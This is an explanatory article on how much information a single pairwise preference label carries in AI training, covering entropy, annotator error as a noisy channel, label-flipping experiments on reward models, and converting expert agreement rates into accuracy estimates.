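# How Much Information a Single Pairwise Preference Label Carries

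## What a preference label records and why it holds at most one bit

A pairwise preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. Developers use these labels to train and compare AI systems, and they buy many of them from people with professional training. Suppose an infectious-disease physician reads a question about how long to treat a bloodstream infection, and then two answers from language models, A and B. Answer A is tidier, but B mentions a follow-up test that A leaves out. After a few minutes the physician clicks on B, and the label is "B over A".

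Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 picks of this kind in *Preferred, Not Safer*. At least 736 clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written which answer. A person who makes such a judgment is an annotator, and one trained in the relevant field, as these clinicians were, is an expert annotator.

When developers train on preference labels, they usually use them to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and one answer and returns a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI trained the reward model to score the preferred answer above the other, with the difference in scores representing the log odds that an annotator would pick the preferred one. The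 reward model received only the annotators' picks, with no record of what they thought while reading. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that score highly.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* credits the word to J. W. Tukey and notes that any device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. The paper treats the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, which depends instead on the set of messages the sender could have selected. For a preference label, that set has two members, however much training the labeler had.

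The 0 or 1 in a database is a binary digit, which is a different thing from a bit. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, compares the confusion to mistaking a pint bottle for a pint of milk: the bottle can hold anything from nothing to a pint, and a binary digit, on average, anything from zero to one bit. How full it is depends on how uncertain the outcome was. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes, and it measures the uncertainty before anyone looks. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p,

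H = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Chance of the expected pick | Bits if the expected pick comes | Bits if the other pick comes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Mutual information is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If all six best-to-worst orders of three answers, A, B and C, are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about the order is log₂(6) = 2.58 bits. When the physician reports "B over A", three orders remain and the uncertainty falls to log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, so the label supplies exactly 1 bit. The opposite pick would supply the same amount.

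### The ceiling

The label in that example carried one bit, which is the most any label can carry on average, whatever the buyer wants to learn from it. Here Y is the label, X is the unknown, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the buyer sees the label.

1. By definition, the information that the label gives about X is the uncertainty before minus the uncertainty after: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).
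2. The same number comes out with the roles exchanged: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Both expressions equal H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y taken together.
3. The uncertainty H(Y|X) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at most H(Y), the label's own entropy.
4. An outcome with two possible values has an entropy of at most log₂(2) = 1 bit, and it reaches that only when the two values are equally likely.

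The one-bit limit holds for any X, whether that is the better answer, a ranking of fifty answers or the physician's whole philosophy of treatment. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) use the same limit ("Each pairwise comparison provides at most one bit") to prove at least how many comparisons a ranking requires.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe comparisons geometrically. When reward functions are weighted sums of features, a comparison divides the space of candidate functions in two and eliminates the side inconsistent with the choice. In their example, a robot can reach a goal by crossing a rug or going around it. A person who chooses the path around the rug rules out every reward function under which crossing the rug is good. The choice gives no information about the value of the goal, because both paths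 reach it. The comparison provides a full bit only if the two sides were equally probable beforehand.

The two possible labels are often not equally likely. Suppose answer A recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, so that anyone familiar with the case would give B a 90% chance of being preferred. The label's entropy is then 0.47 bits, and a thousand such labels hold at most 469 bits. A surprising pick of A would carry 3.32 bits, more than the one-bit ceiling, because the ceiling applies only to the average. A is picked one time in ten, and a pick of B carries only 0.15 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

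A label's entropy depends on what the predictor already knows. The label on that same pair may have an entropy of a full bit for a buyer who knows no medicine, but less than half a bit for a reward model that already puts 90% probability on B. As the reward model improves, more labels on the same sort of pair therefore tend to give it less information, even if the annotators are as good as ever.

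This gives a buyer a reason to choose pairs with care. *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (2016) describes an algorithm that orders a list by asking people questions. At each step it picks the comparison with the highest expected information, which the paper notes is greatest when each response has probability 1/2. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test, in which an optometrist finds a good lens among millions of possible prescriptions after a handful of answers to "better or worse?" Twenty answers at a full bit each could separate about a million equally likely prescriptions (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and an optometrist with a rough idea of the patient's eyesight needs fewer. Jamieson and Nowak also study rankings in which the objects sit at known points in a space of few dimensions and a person ranks them by distance from some ideal point. They show that the number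 of well-chosen comparisons needed to recover the ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects. Randomly chosen pairs require almost every possible comparison, because the earlier answers already settle most of the later ones.

Even when a label is equally likely to go either way, it can carry little or no information about X, because its entropy sets only an upper limit. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if the annotator ignores the difference that matters and has no default leaning, the label is a fair coin flip, with one bit of entropy but no information about which answer is better. An algorithm that selects 50–50 pairs can end up collecting these labels. Ordinary mistakes also reduce the information, but by less.

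### Apparent exceptions

Most of the information in a labelled comparison is in the answers, which the physician did not supply. Two 300-word answers take up tens of thousands of binary digits as plain text, and a language model can learn a good deal of medicine by training on them. A buyer who already has both answers gains at most one bit from seeing the label. The four steps of the proof still hold if every entropy is conditioned on the texts.

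A ranking of more than two outputs can hold more than one bit. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that m items have m! possible orders, so an order encodes log(m!) bits. A ranking of four outputs can hold up to log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits, because the annotator chooses from 24 possible orders instead of two.

Confusion about how much information a label holds comes from how developers store rankings. To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine outputs at a time, then turned each ranking into every pair it implies. A ranking of four outputs produces 6 labels but holds at most log₂(4!) ≈ 4.6 bits, so its labels average at most 0.76 bits each. A ranking of nine produces 36 labels and holds at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, which is about half a bit per label.

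In the three-answer example, the second and third labels each carry less than 1 bit on average because earlier labels make their results partly predictable. The first label, "B over A", supplies 1 bit. Only one of the three remaining orders puts A above C, so the comparison of A with C has odds of one to two and an entropy of 0.92 bits. If A beats C, then B must also beat C, and the last label adds nothing. If C beats A, which happens two times in three, the last label is equally likely to go either way and adds a full bit. The last label therefore adds 0.67 bits on average, and the three amounts sum to 2.58 bits, the entropy of the whole ranking.

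When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these overlapping comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training data at the expense of new cases. They attributed this to the strong correlation among comparisons from the same task; each output also appeared in several separate training updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. A dataset described as having "36 labels" may contain fewer than 36 separate judgments.

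Annotators also reveal information through how they work. A physician who can choose pairs from a queue and always skips the pediatric ones reveals something about their expertise. Jeon and colleagues treat a person's decision about which kind of feedback to give as another choice, which provides its own evidence about what the person wants.

Response time also carries information about how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence drifts toward one answer or the other, with random jitter, until it hits a threshold and the person chooses. The drift is faster when the difference in value is larger, so a quick choice suggests a big difference. The label alone gives the direction of the difference, and combining it with the response time also gives a measurement of the size. According to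 *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times add information about strength on pairs where the preference is strong. The label has the lowest entropy on those pairs because it is easiest to predict.

Timing is probably a rougher guide in expert work than in quick laboratory choices, since a physician may take four minutes because of a long answer or an interruption by phone. Response times and logs of skipped pairs are separate records from the label. Each has more than two possible values, so the label's one-bit limit does not apply to them. If the buyer stores only "B over A", the extra information is lost.

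### Four questions a label may answer

A figure in bits is meaningful only if we say what the information is about. Buyers want to learn at least four things from the physician's click: which output is better, by how much, why, and what another expert would say. The click carries at most one bit about all four combined, because the unknown X in the proof can represent all of them at once.

The annotator was asked which output is better, and the answer to that question can take up the label's entire bit. "Better" means better than the alternative on the screen. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. An annotator's choice of B therefore doesn't establish whether a doctor should act on B.

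*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a single binary choice shows which option is preferred but not how strongly. If the physician never errs, the label is the same whether B is barely or vastly better. Many labels together can reveal the size of a difference, but only because picks vary, and doing so requires a model of how they vary, such as the logistic model used for most reward models.

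*What another expert would say* depends on how far experts share their standards. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but these annotators had all passed the same screening test, and two specialists trained in different hospitals may have less in common.

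The click gives the least information about why the annotator preferred an output. The physician may have chosen B because of the follow-up test, its length or its confident tone, and the label would be the same in each case. Elhassan and colleagues could examine the reasons because their clinicians had also scored the answers on separate criteria, from −2 to +2. Surface features (length, clarity, completeness) accounted for slightly more of the variation in picks than the clinicians' own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model received failing harmlessness scores in 18% of ratings, compared with 5% for the third most preferred. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking their safety. They do show that a buyer needs to collect more than the picks to learn whether clinicians chose an answer because it was safe.

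## How random errors shrink the bit

Physicians sometimes pick the worse answer because they misread a dose, tire near the end of a batch, or press the wrong button. A simple way to measure how much information these errors remove is to treat the annotator as a noisy channel. The model assumes that one of the two outputs is better, and that the annotator picks it with probability 1 − e and the other with probability e, the error rate. It also assumes that e is the same for every pair and that errors are independent. Real annotators err more often on close pairs, so the model is a baseline.

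Shannon considered a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting the ten expected errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. A channel that outputs coin flips transmits no information, but subtracting its expected errors would still give 500 bits a second, because half of its digits match by chance.

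### The information left in one label

Let X be the better output and Y the label, and suppose a buyer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be better.

1. The label is equally likely to go either way, because errors in both directions are equally common. Its entropy H(Y) is 1 bit.
2. For someone who knows which output is better, the only remaining uncertainty about the label is whether the annotator erred. That uncertainty, H(Y|X), is the entropy of an event with probability e, or H(e).
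3. The information that the label gives about the better output is the difference: I(X;Y) = 1 − H(e).

| Error rate | Bits lost, H(e) | Bits left, 1 − H(e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 18% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first few errors remove the most information. An annotator who is right nine times in ten provides only about half a bit per label. The 18% row appears again below because 18% is a plausible error rate for real annotators, since two people who err independently at that rate agree on about 70% of pairs.

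A thousand labels at 18% error contain about 180 mistakes but lose about 680 bits. Shannon explained the gap by imagining an observer who sees both the original message and the received one and sends corrections. The observer only has to identify which digits are wrong, since a wrong binary digit has just one possible correction. This takes H(e) bits per digit, exactly the amount the noise removed, so identifying the 180 mistakes among the thousand labels takes about 680 bits.

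The table assumes a buyer with no prior opinion. In the earlier drug-allergy example, the buyer was already 90% sure of B, and an 18% error rate cuts the label's information from 0.47 bits to 0.12. The label's entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.80 bits because errors make the label harder to predict, but 0.68 of those bits are noise.

### Several labels on the same pair

Buyers often respond to errors by asking several people about each pair. Suppose three physicians compare the same two answers, and each errs independently 18% of the time. The first label gives 0.32 bits about which answer is better, the second adds 0.20 and the third adds 0.14, for a total of 0.65 bits after rounding. If the physicians had labelled three different pairs, the buyer would have received 0.96 bits in total.

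How much the third label adds depends on the first two. If the first two physicians agree, their pick is 95% likely to be right, and a third label adds only 0.06 bits. If they disagree, the odds return to 50–50 and the third label adds 0.32 bits, as much as a label on a fresh pair. Asking a third physician only after a disagreement gives the same majority verdict as always asking three, but takes an average of 2.3 labels per pair instead of 3.

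The majority vote of three physicians is wrong 8.6% of the time, less than half as often as one physician. A buyer who records only the winner keeps 0.58 of the 0.65 bits in the three labels. It is worth storing the vote count as well, because a unanimous verdict is right 99% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right 82% of the time, no more often than a single label.

Repetition still makes sense when the buyer has to get a particular pair right, as in a test set, where a wrong label would distort the score of every model tested. It also makes sense when fresh pairs are scarce or the buyer wants to estimate how often annotators err. Collecting a fixed number of votes per pair is wasteful in these cases. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a procedure that updates the probability of each ordering after every vote and stops at a chosen level of confidence. At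 18% error, a lead of two votes gives 95% confidence and takes 2.8 labels on average, while a lead of three gives 99% and takes 4.6.

All these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the three physicians learned the same outdated guideline, they may all pick the worse answer, and the buyer would be nearly certain it was the better one.

### When the quality gap is small

Careful annotators can disagree about close pairs, although we have so far assumed that an annotator who makes no slips always picks the better output. Suppose A and B are so similar that 55% of careful physicians would pick B and 45% would pick A. The buyer now wants to learn this split because it indicates the size of the quality gap. Random flips reverse some of the picks, as when a physician who meant to pick B clicks on A, or vice versa.

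If p is the share of careful picks that go to B and flips occur at rate e, the recorded share is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this formula in which e can differ from pair to pair. The recorded share can also be written as ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flips multiply the lean towards B, p − ½, by 1 − 2e. At an 18% flip rate, the 5-point lean towards B shrinks to 3.2 points, and the buyer records 53.2% instead of 55%.

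Flipping 18% of the labels at random shrinks a 5-point lean to 3.2 points but hardly changes the random scatter in the count. For a nearly even pair, the share of n labels that favor one option has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A 5-point lean is therefore two standard errors from an even split after 400 labels, and a 3.2-point lean is after about 977. The required number of labels grows with the inverse square of the lean, so a flip rate of e multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.4 at an 18% flip rate.

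This factor applies to small gaps. If 90% of careful physicians would pick B, the same random flips multiply the number of labels needed to estimate that share by about 5. Careful picks vary little on such a pair, and the flips both add variation and pull the observed share toward 50%.

The loss in bits suggests a different factor. A label with 0.32 bits left is worth slightly less than a third of an error-free one, so it takes 3.1 of them, spread over different pairs, to match one full bit. The two factors differ because an error-free label on a clear pair establishes which option is preferred, and flips remove that certainty, whereas a label on a close pair is weak evidence even without flips. If the buyer knows that the split is 55–45 but not which way it leans, an error-free label carries 0.0072 bits about the direction. Flips at 18% reduce this to 0.0030 bits, a factor of 2.4.

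When a noisy channel flips each digit with a fixed probability e, it passes on at most (1 − 2e)² of the information that reaches it, or 41% at an 18% flip rate. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) studies such limits and uses this channel as its running example. At that flip rate, labels on nearly even pairs keep almost 41% of their information, while a label that would have carried a full bit keeps 32%.

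A buyer should therefore use 1 − H(e) to measure how much a label reveals about which output is better when a careful annotator would know. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² applies to estimating the size or direction of a small gap, which takes many labels even without flips.

### How many noisy comparisons it takes to sort a list

Sorting gives the loss in bits a practical meaning. Suppose a buyer wants to put n answers in order from best to worst. With perfect comparisons, good algorithms need about n log₂ n of them. Gu and Xu asked how many it takes when each comparison comes out wrong with probability e, and they proved that for long lists the number is n log₂ n multiplied by

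1/(1 − H(e)) + 1/((1 − 2e) · log₂((1 − e)/e)).

The first term comes from the information needed to determine the order. An order of n items holds about n log₂ n bits, and each comparison supplies at most 1 − H(e). The second term comes from the accuracy needed to get the whole list right. Every item has to be on the correct side of its neighbour, and with n neighbouring pairs, the chance of a mistake on each has to be below about 1/n. Reaching that level requires comparing the same two items repeatedly.

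Gu and Xu showed that the same comparisons can't serve both purposes, so the two terms must be added. They considered an easier task in which the true order is divided into small groups of neighbours, and the algorithm only has to put each item in the right group. This task alone requires the number of comparisons in the first term, all of them between items in different groups. Ordering the items within each group requires the additional comparisons in the second term.

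| Error rate | To match one error-free bit | To measure a small gap | To sort a long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 18% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 34 | 25 | 43 |

The columns show how many times more labels each job takes than it would without random errors. Sorting 1,000 answers takes roughly 10,000 error-free comparisons, or about 38,000 at an 18% error rate.

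Gu and Xu's algorithm also reserves heavy repetition for items that end up close together. The obvious method asks every question about log n times and takes the majority, which raises the total number of questions from the order of n log n to n (log n)². Their algorithm instead starts by sorting a small sample of the items and using it to divide the list into short stretches. It then places each remaining item in a stretch with only moderate confidence and fixes the few misplaced ones later.

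Repeating a message makes errors rarer, but it drives the transmission rate towards zero. Shannon proved that a good code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below 1 − H(e). Annotators can't encode their judgments, but overlapping comparisons can also help reveal errors, because a wrong "A over C" tends to conflict with "B over A" and "C over B" taken together.

The sorting result assumes that the buyer can ask about the same pair again and get an independent answer. Gu and Xu note that if each pair can be compared only once, no algorithm can reliably recover the complete order, however small the error rate. The buyer has much the same problem with a panel of experts who share a misconception, since asking them again produces the same mistake.

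### Training on flipped labels

Researchers can measure how label errors affect a trained model by flipping some of the labels before training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves at most 16% of the information in a label, yet the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best test accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, a model that keeps 79% of a best accuracy of 70% gets only 55% of pairs right.

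Newer experiments show the same pattern in accuracy but more damage on other measures. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs of chatbot replies. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% flipped, accuracy was still above 61%, and it fell to chance only when half the labels were flipped.

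Wu also measured the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected reply. The margin halved at a flip rate of 16% in this model and 33% in one with 2 billion parameters. Under the factor 1 − 2e, which applies to small quality gaps, it should halve at 25%, between the two. Wu then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The model trained on 50% flipped labels did no better than a random pick, even though the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of replies grew.

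*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on reward models trained on graded labels after the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84% with clean labels, 80% with a quarter of them replaced, 76% with half replaced, and 53%, close to chance, with all replaced. A random label points the right way about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses only about a quarter of them.

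Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and it tolerates randomly flipped labels about as well. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data scored 63.3% with the original labels, 62.9% with 20% of them flipped at random, and 57.0% with 40% flipped.

The largest of these experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had this model label 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then used the small models to select answers and measured how much better those answers scored under the large model. The improvement grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. In a second run, the large model chose each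 label at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference between its scores for the two answers, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The improvement still followed roughly the same curve, though the fit was a little looser.

### Why models tolerate so much noise

A reward model learns patterns that hold across many training pairs, so random errors in individual labels largely cancel. Suppose that, in 10,000 otherwise evenly matched pairs, careful physicians prefer the answer that mentions a follow-up test 60% of the time. After 18% of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded share is 56.4%. That is still almost 13 standard errors from an even split, so the pattern is easy to detect even though each label has lost most of its information. Shannon made a similar point about English, where readers can correct many wrong letters from context.

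Accuracy also understates the loss because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and uniform random flips shrink the underlying preferences towards 50–50 without reversing them. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models, whose predicted probabilities drifted towards one half as the noise increased. Errors in the test labels reduce the measured loss further. If 18% of the test labels are wrong at random, a true drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy is measured as 6.4.

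Many datasets also have more labels than they need. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data improved accuracy only slightly, by 2.4% to 4.7% on the dataset that gained the most. At an 18% flip rate, the factor of 2.4 makes 300,000 labels about as useful as 123,000 clean ones for measuring small gaps. If a model's improvement is proportional to √(log M), as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, that reduction lowers the improvement by less than 4%. The same proportional loss of labels would matter far more to a buyer with 500 labels from rare specialists.

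Other kinds of training are less tolerant of errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines a method that uses recorded solutions instead of preference labels, rewarding a language model when its answer to a problem matches the recorded one. As the share of wrong recorded solutions rose, accuracy on mathematics tests fell steadily. Losses were measurable when 20–30% of the recorded solutions were wrong, and no level of noise was safe.

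### Uneven errors

Very different annotators can average an 18% error rate. Suppose that a physician who never errs gives 64 of 100 labels, and someone who clicks at random gives the other 36 and gets about 18 of them wrong. For a buyer who can't tell which annotator gave which label, the 100 labels carry 32 bits. A buyer who can tell can discard the random labels and keep 64 bits.

Smaller differences in error rate help too. If half the pairs have an error rate of 8% and the other half 28%, the average is still 18%, but a buyer who knows which pairs are which gets 0.37 bits per label instead of 0.32. The gain comes from the shape of 1 − H(e), the information per label at error rate e, which falls steeply at low error rates and flattens out near 50%. Lowering the rate from 18% to zero gains 0.68 bits, while raising it from 18% to 36% loses only 0.26.

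An annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided whoever uses the labels knows to reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training simulated robots. Its method learns a trust value for each annotator along with the reward. The value becomes positive for reliable annotators, moves towards zero for random ones and turns negative for those who consistently choose the worse option. The method needs a record of who gave each label, but not repeated labels. It also needs a majority of annotators to be reliable, because reversing both the reward and every trust value would fit the data equally well. In synthetic tests with such a majority, it found the right direction about 99% of the time.

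Xu and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a flip for each pair. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, choosing the pairs by features of the text such as length. With 40% flipped, ordinary DPO scored 52% on one dataset and 59% on the other, while a version that also learned which labels were likely to have been flipped scored 71% and 99%. The simulated flips were easy to predict, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimated and true flip probabilities. A tired physician's mistakes may be harder to predict from the text.

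Uneven errors are dangerous when they follow a pattern the buyer doesn't know about, because the model learns that pattern as if it were a preference, whereas it can average out random errors. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of labels based on answer length reduced DPO's accuracy to 51.7%, which was worse than flipping 40% at random. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed 40% of the smaller reward model's choices, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%.

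## What agreement between experts says about their accuracy

A buyer can seldom measure an expert's error rate directly, because that would require knowing which output is better. The buyer can much more easily measure how often two experts give the same label to the same pair. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared work such as reports and spreadsheets, some made by AI models and some by people in the same occupation. Two experts who graded the same piece agreed about 71% of the time.

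Two equally accurate experts who err independently will agree on 71% of pairs if each is right about 82% of the time. People often mistake 71% agreement for 71% accuracy, but experts with that accuracy would agree on only 59% of pairs.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two annotators each pick the better output with probability q, and their errors are independent.

1. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate is therefore a = q² + (1 − q)².
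2. Multiplying this out and rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)².
3. Solving for q gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

| | 60% agreement | 71% agreement | 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| Bits about which output is better | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Bits about a second expert's label | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The equation has a second solution, in which each expert is right only 18% of the time. Two such experts would also agree on 71% of pairs, so the formula works only if the buyer has reason to believe that the experts do better than chance.

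One label is weaker evidence about a second expert's label than about which output is better, because the second expert also makes mistakes. At 71% agreement, if a physician picks B, there is an 82% chance that B is better but only a 71% chance that a colleague will also pick B. The middle row is for a buyer who wants to know which answer is better, and the bottom row is for one who wants to predict the next physician's label. The bottom row is safer because it follows directly from the agreement rate when both labels are equally common, and it would hold even if neither output were objectively better.

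Accuracy is hard to estimate precisely from a low agreement rate. If 200 pairs each get two labels and the experts agree on 60% of them, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 7 percentage points. Accuracy could then be between 63% and 79%, and each label could carry between 0.05 and 0.26 bits about which output is better.

Experts may also differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are q₁ and q₂, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1), so a alone does not determine both. For example, an agreement rate of 71% fits two experts who are each right 82% of the time, but also one who is always right and one who is right 71% of the time.

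A third expert makes it possible to calculate each expert's accuracy. Suppose experts 1 and 2 agree on 78% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 67.5%. The corresponding values of 2a − 1 are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. For expert 1, (2q₁ − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.40/0.35 = 0.64, so expert 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for expert 2 and 75% for expert 3. Applying the simple formula to the average agreement rate gives 83%, which is also the average of the three accuracies, so moderate differences between experts have little effect on the estimate.

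### Kappa and the number of labels needed

Many papers report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general formula, κ = (a − p)/(1 − p), where a is the observed agreement and p is the agreement expected by chance. In the simplest definition of chance, both observers toss a fair coin, so p is 0.5 and κ = 2a − 1.

By step 2 above, kappa equals (2q − 1)², or (1 − 2e)² in terms of the error rate e. Measuring a small quality gap therefore takes 1/κ times as many labels as it would if the labels had no errors. That is about 2.4 times as many at a kappa of 0.42, and five times as many at 0.20.

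Kappa has this meaning only when there are two possible labels and both are equally common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on records of AI systems at work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.067, because nearly all the items were marked "correct". Two people who each marked a random 96% of items "correct" would agree about 92% of the time. Buyers of preference labels can avoid this problem by randomizing which output appears as A, which makes the two labels about equally common.

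Annotators are less likely to agree by chance when they have more options. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators gave each of 100 pairs one of four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three agreed on 70 pairs and all three differed on 5, so the agreement rate *a* was 78%. Kappa was 0.71, higher than the 0.57 that 2*a* − 1 would give. Using the inverse of that kappa would understate the number of labels needed.

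### Agreement rates in practice

GDPval reports 70.8% agreement between expert graders. Each verdict counts as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two verdicts. A tie and a pick therefore count as half agreement, so the figure is not the share of identical verdicts. Three experts in the relevant occupation graded each sample, and a comparison took over an hour on average. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and they judged the model's work better in about 23% of their ratings.

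*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) may have the cleanest figures for converting agreement to accuracy. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree chose which of two AI-written research reports they preferred, and each of the 5,651 pairs was labelled by three of them. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Their kappa was 0.428, which is exactly 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. If they erred independently and equally often on every pair, each was right about 83% of the time.

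Other expert studies report much lower agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long AI-written answers to computer-science questions, with two experts on each comparison. The two agreed 55.0% of the time, but this counts a tie from one and a pick from the other as a disagreement. The paper reports 82.9% agreement with half credit for such cases, which can't be right because half credit could add at most 22.5 points to 55.0%. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the experts picked opposite sides on about 17% of pairs.

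In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer scientists which of two AI-generated research ideas they would rather invest time and resources in. On 1,675 tasks that at least two of them reviewed, agreement was 56.8%, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. In small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each, agreement was about 54%.

Two other results in the paper suggest that the computer scientists agreed on more than 56.8% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.61, which normally corresponds to an agreement rate of about 77% when about 11% of verdicts are ties. The best AI judge also matched the experts' verdicts 72.6% of the time. If experts agreed on only 56.8% of pairs and erred independently, even a perfect judge could match them only about 68% of the time. The 56.8% figure may be due more to how the paper counted ties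 than to disagreement among the experts.

*TripScore* (2025) is unusual in reporting the accuracy implied by its annotators' agreement. Three annotators judged travel plans, choosing from three possible answers, and any two of them agreed 71.7% of the time. The paper assumes that an annotator who errs is equally likely to give either wrong answer, so agreement a and accuracy q are related by a = q² + (1 − q)²/2, which gives an accuracy of 83.9%.

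That assumption is doubtful when annotators can also call a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and a group hired from the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other preferred one response. Mistaking a small difference for a tie seems to be much more common than getting the direction wrong. Under GDPval's half-credit rule, agreement on the same labels would be 83%, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

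| Source | What annotators judged | Annotators | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | 3 experts per sample | Half credit for a tie against a pick | 70.8% |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 3 of 16 experts per pair | Experts asked to choose one report | 71.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Long answers in computer science | 2 of 5 experts per pair | A tie against a pick is a disagreement | 55.0% |
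| Chen and colleagues | Research ideas | 105 experts, at least 2 per task | Half a vote for each side | 56.8% |
| *TripScore* | Travel plans | 3 per item | Three possible answers | 71.7% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Replies to prompts | One trained group, one public group | A tie against a pick is a disagreement | 70% |

Older figures are similar. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group about 77%. They also cited 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization. On MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots, human judges agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when a tie counted as a third answer.

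### Hard pairs or careless experts

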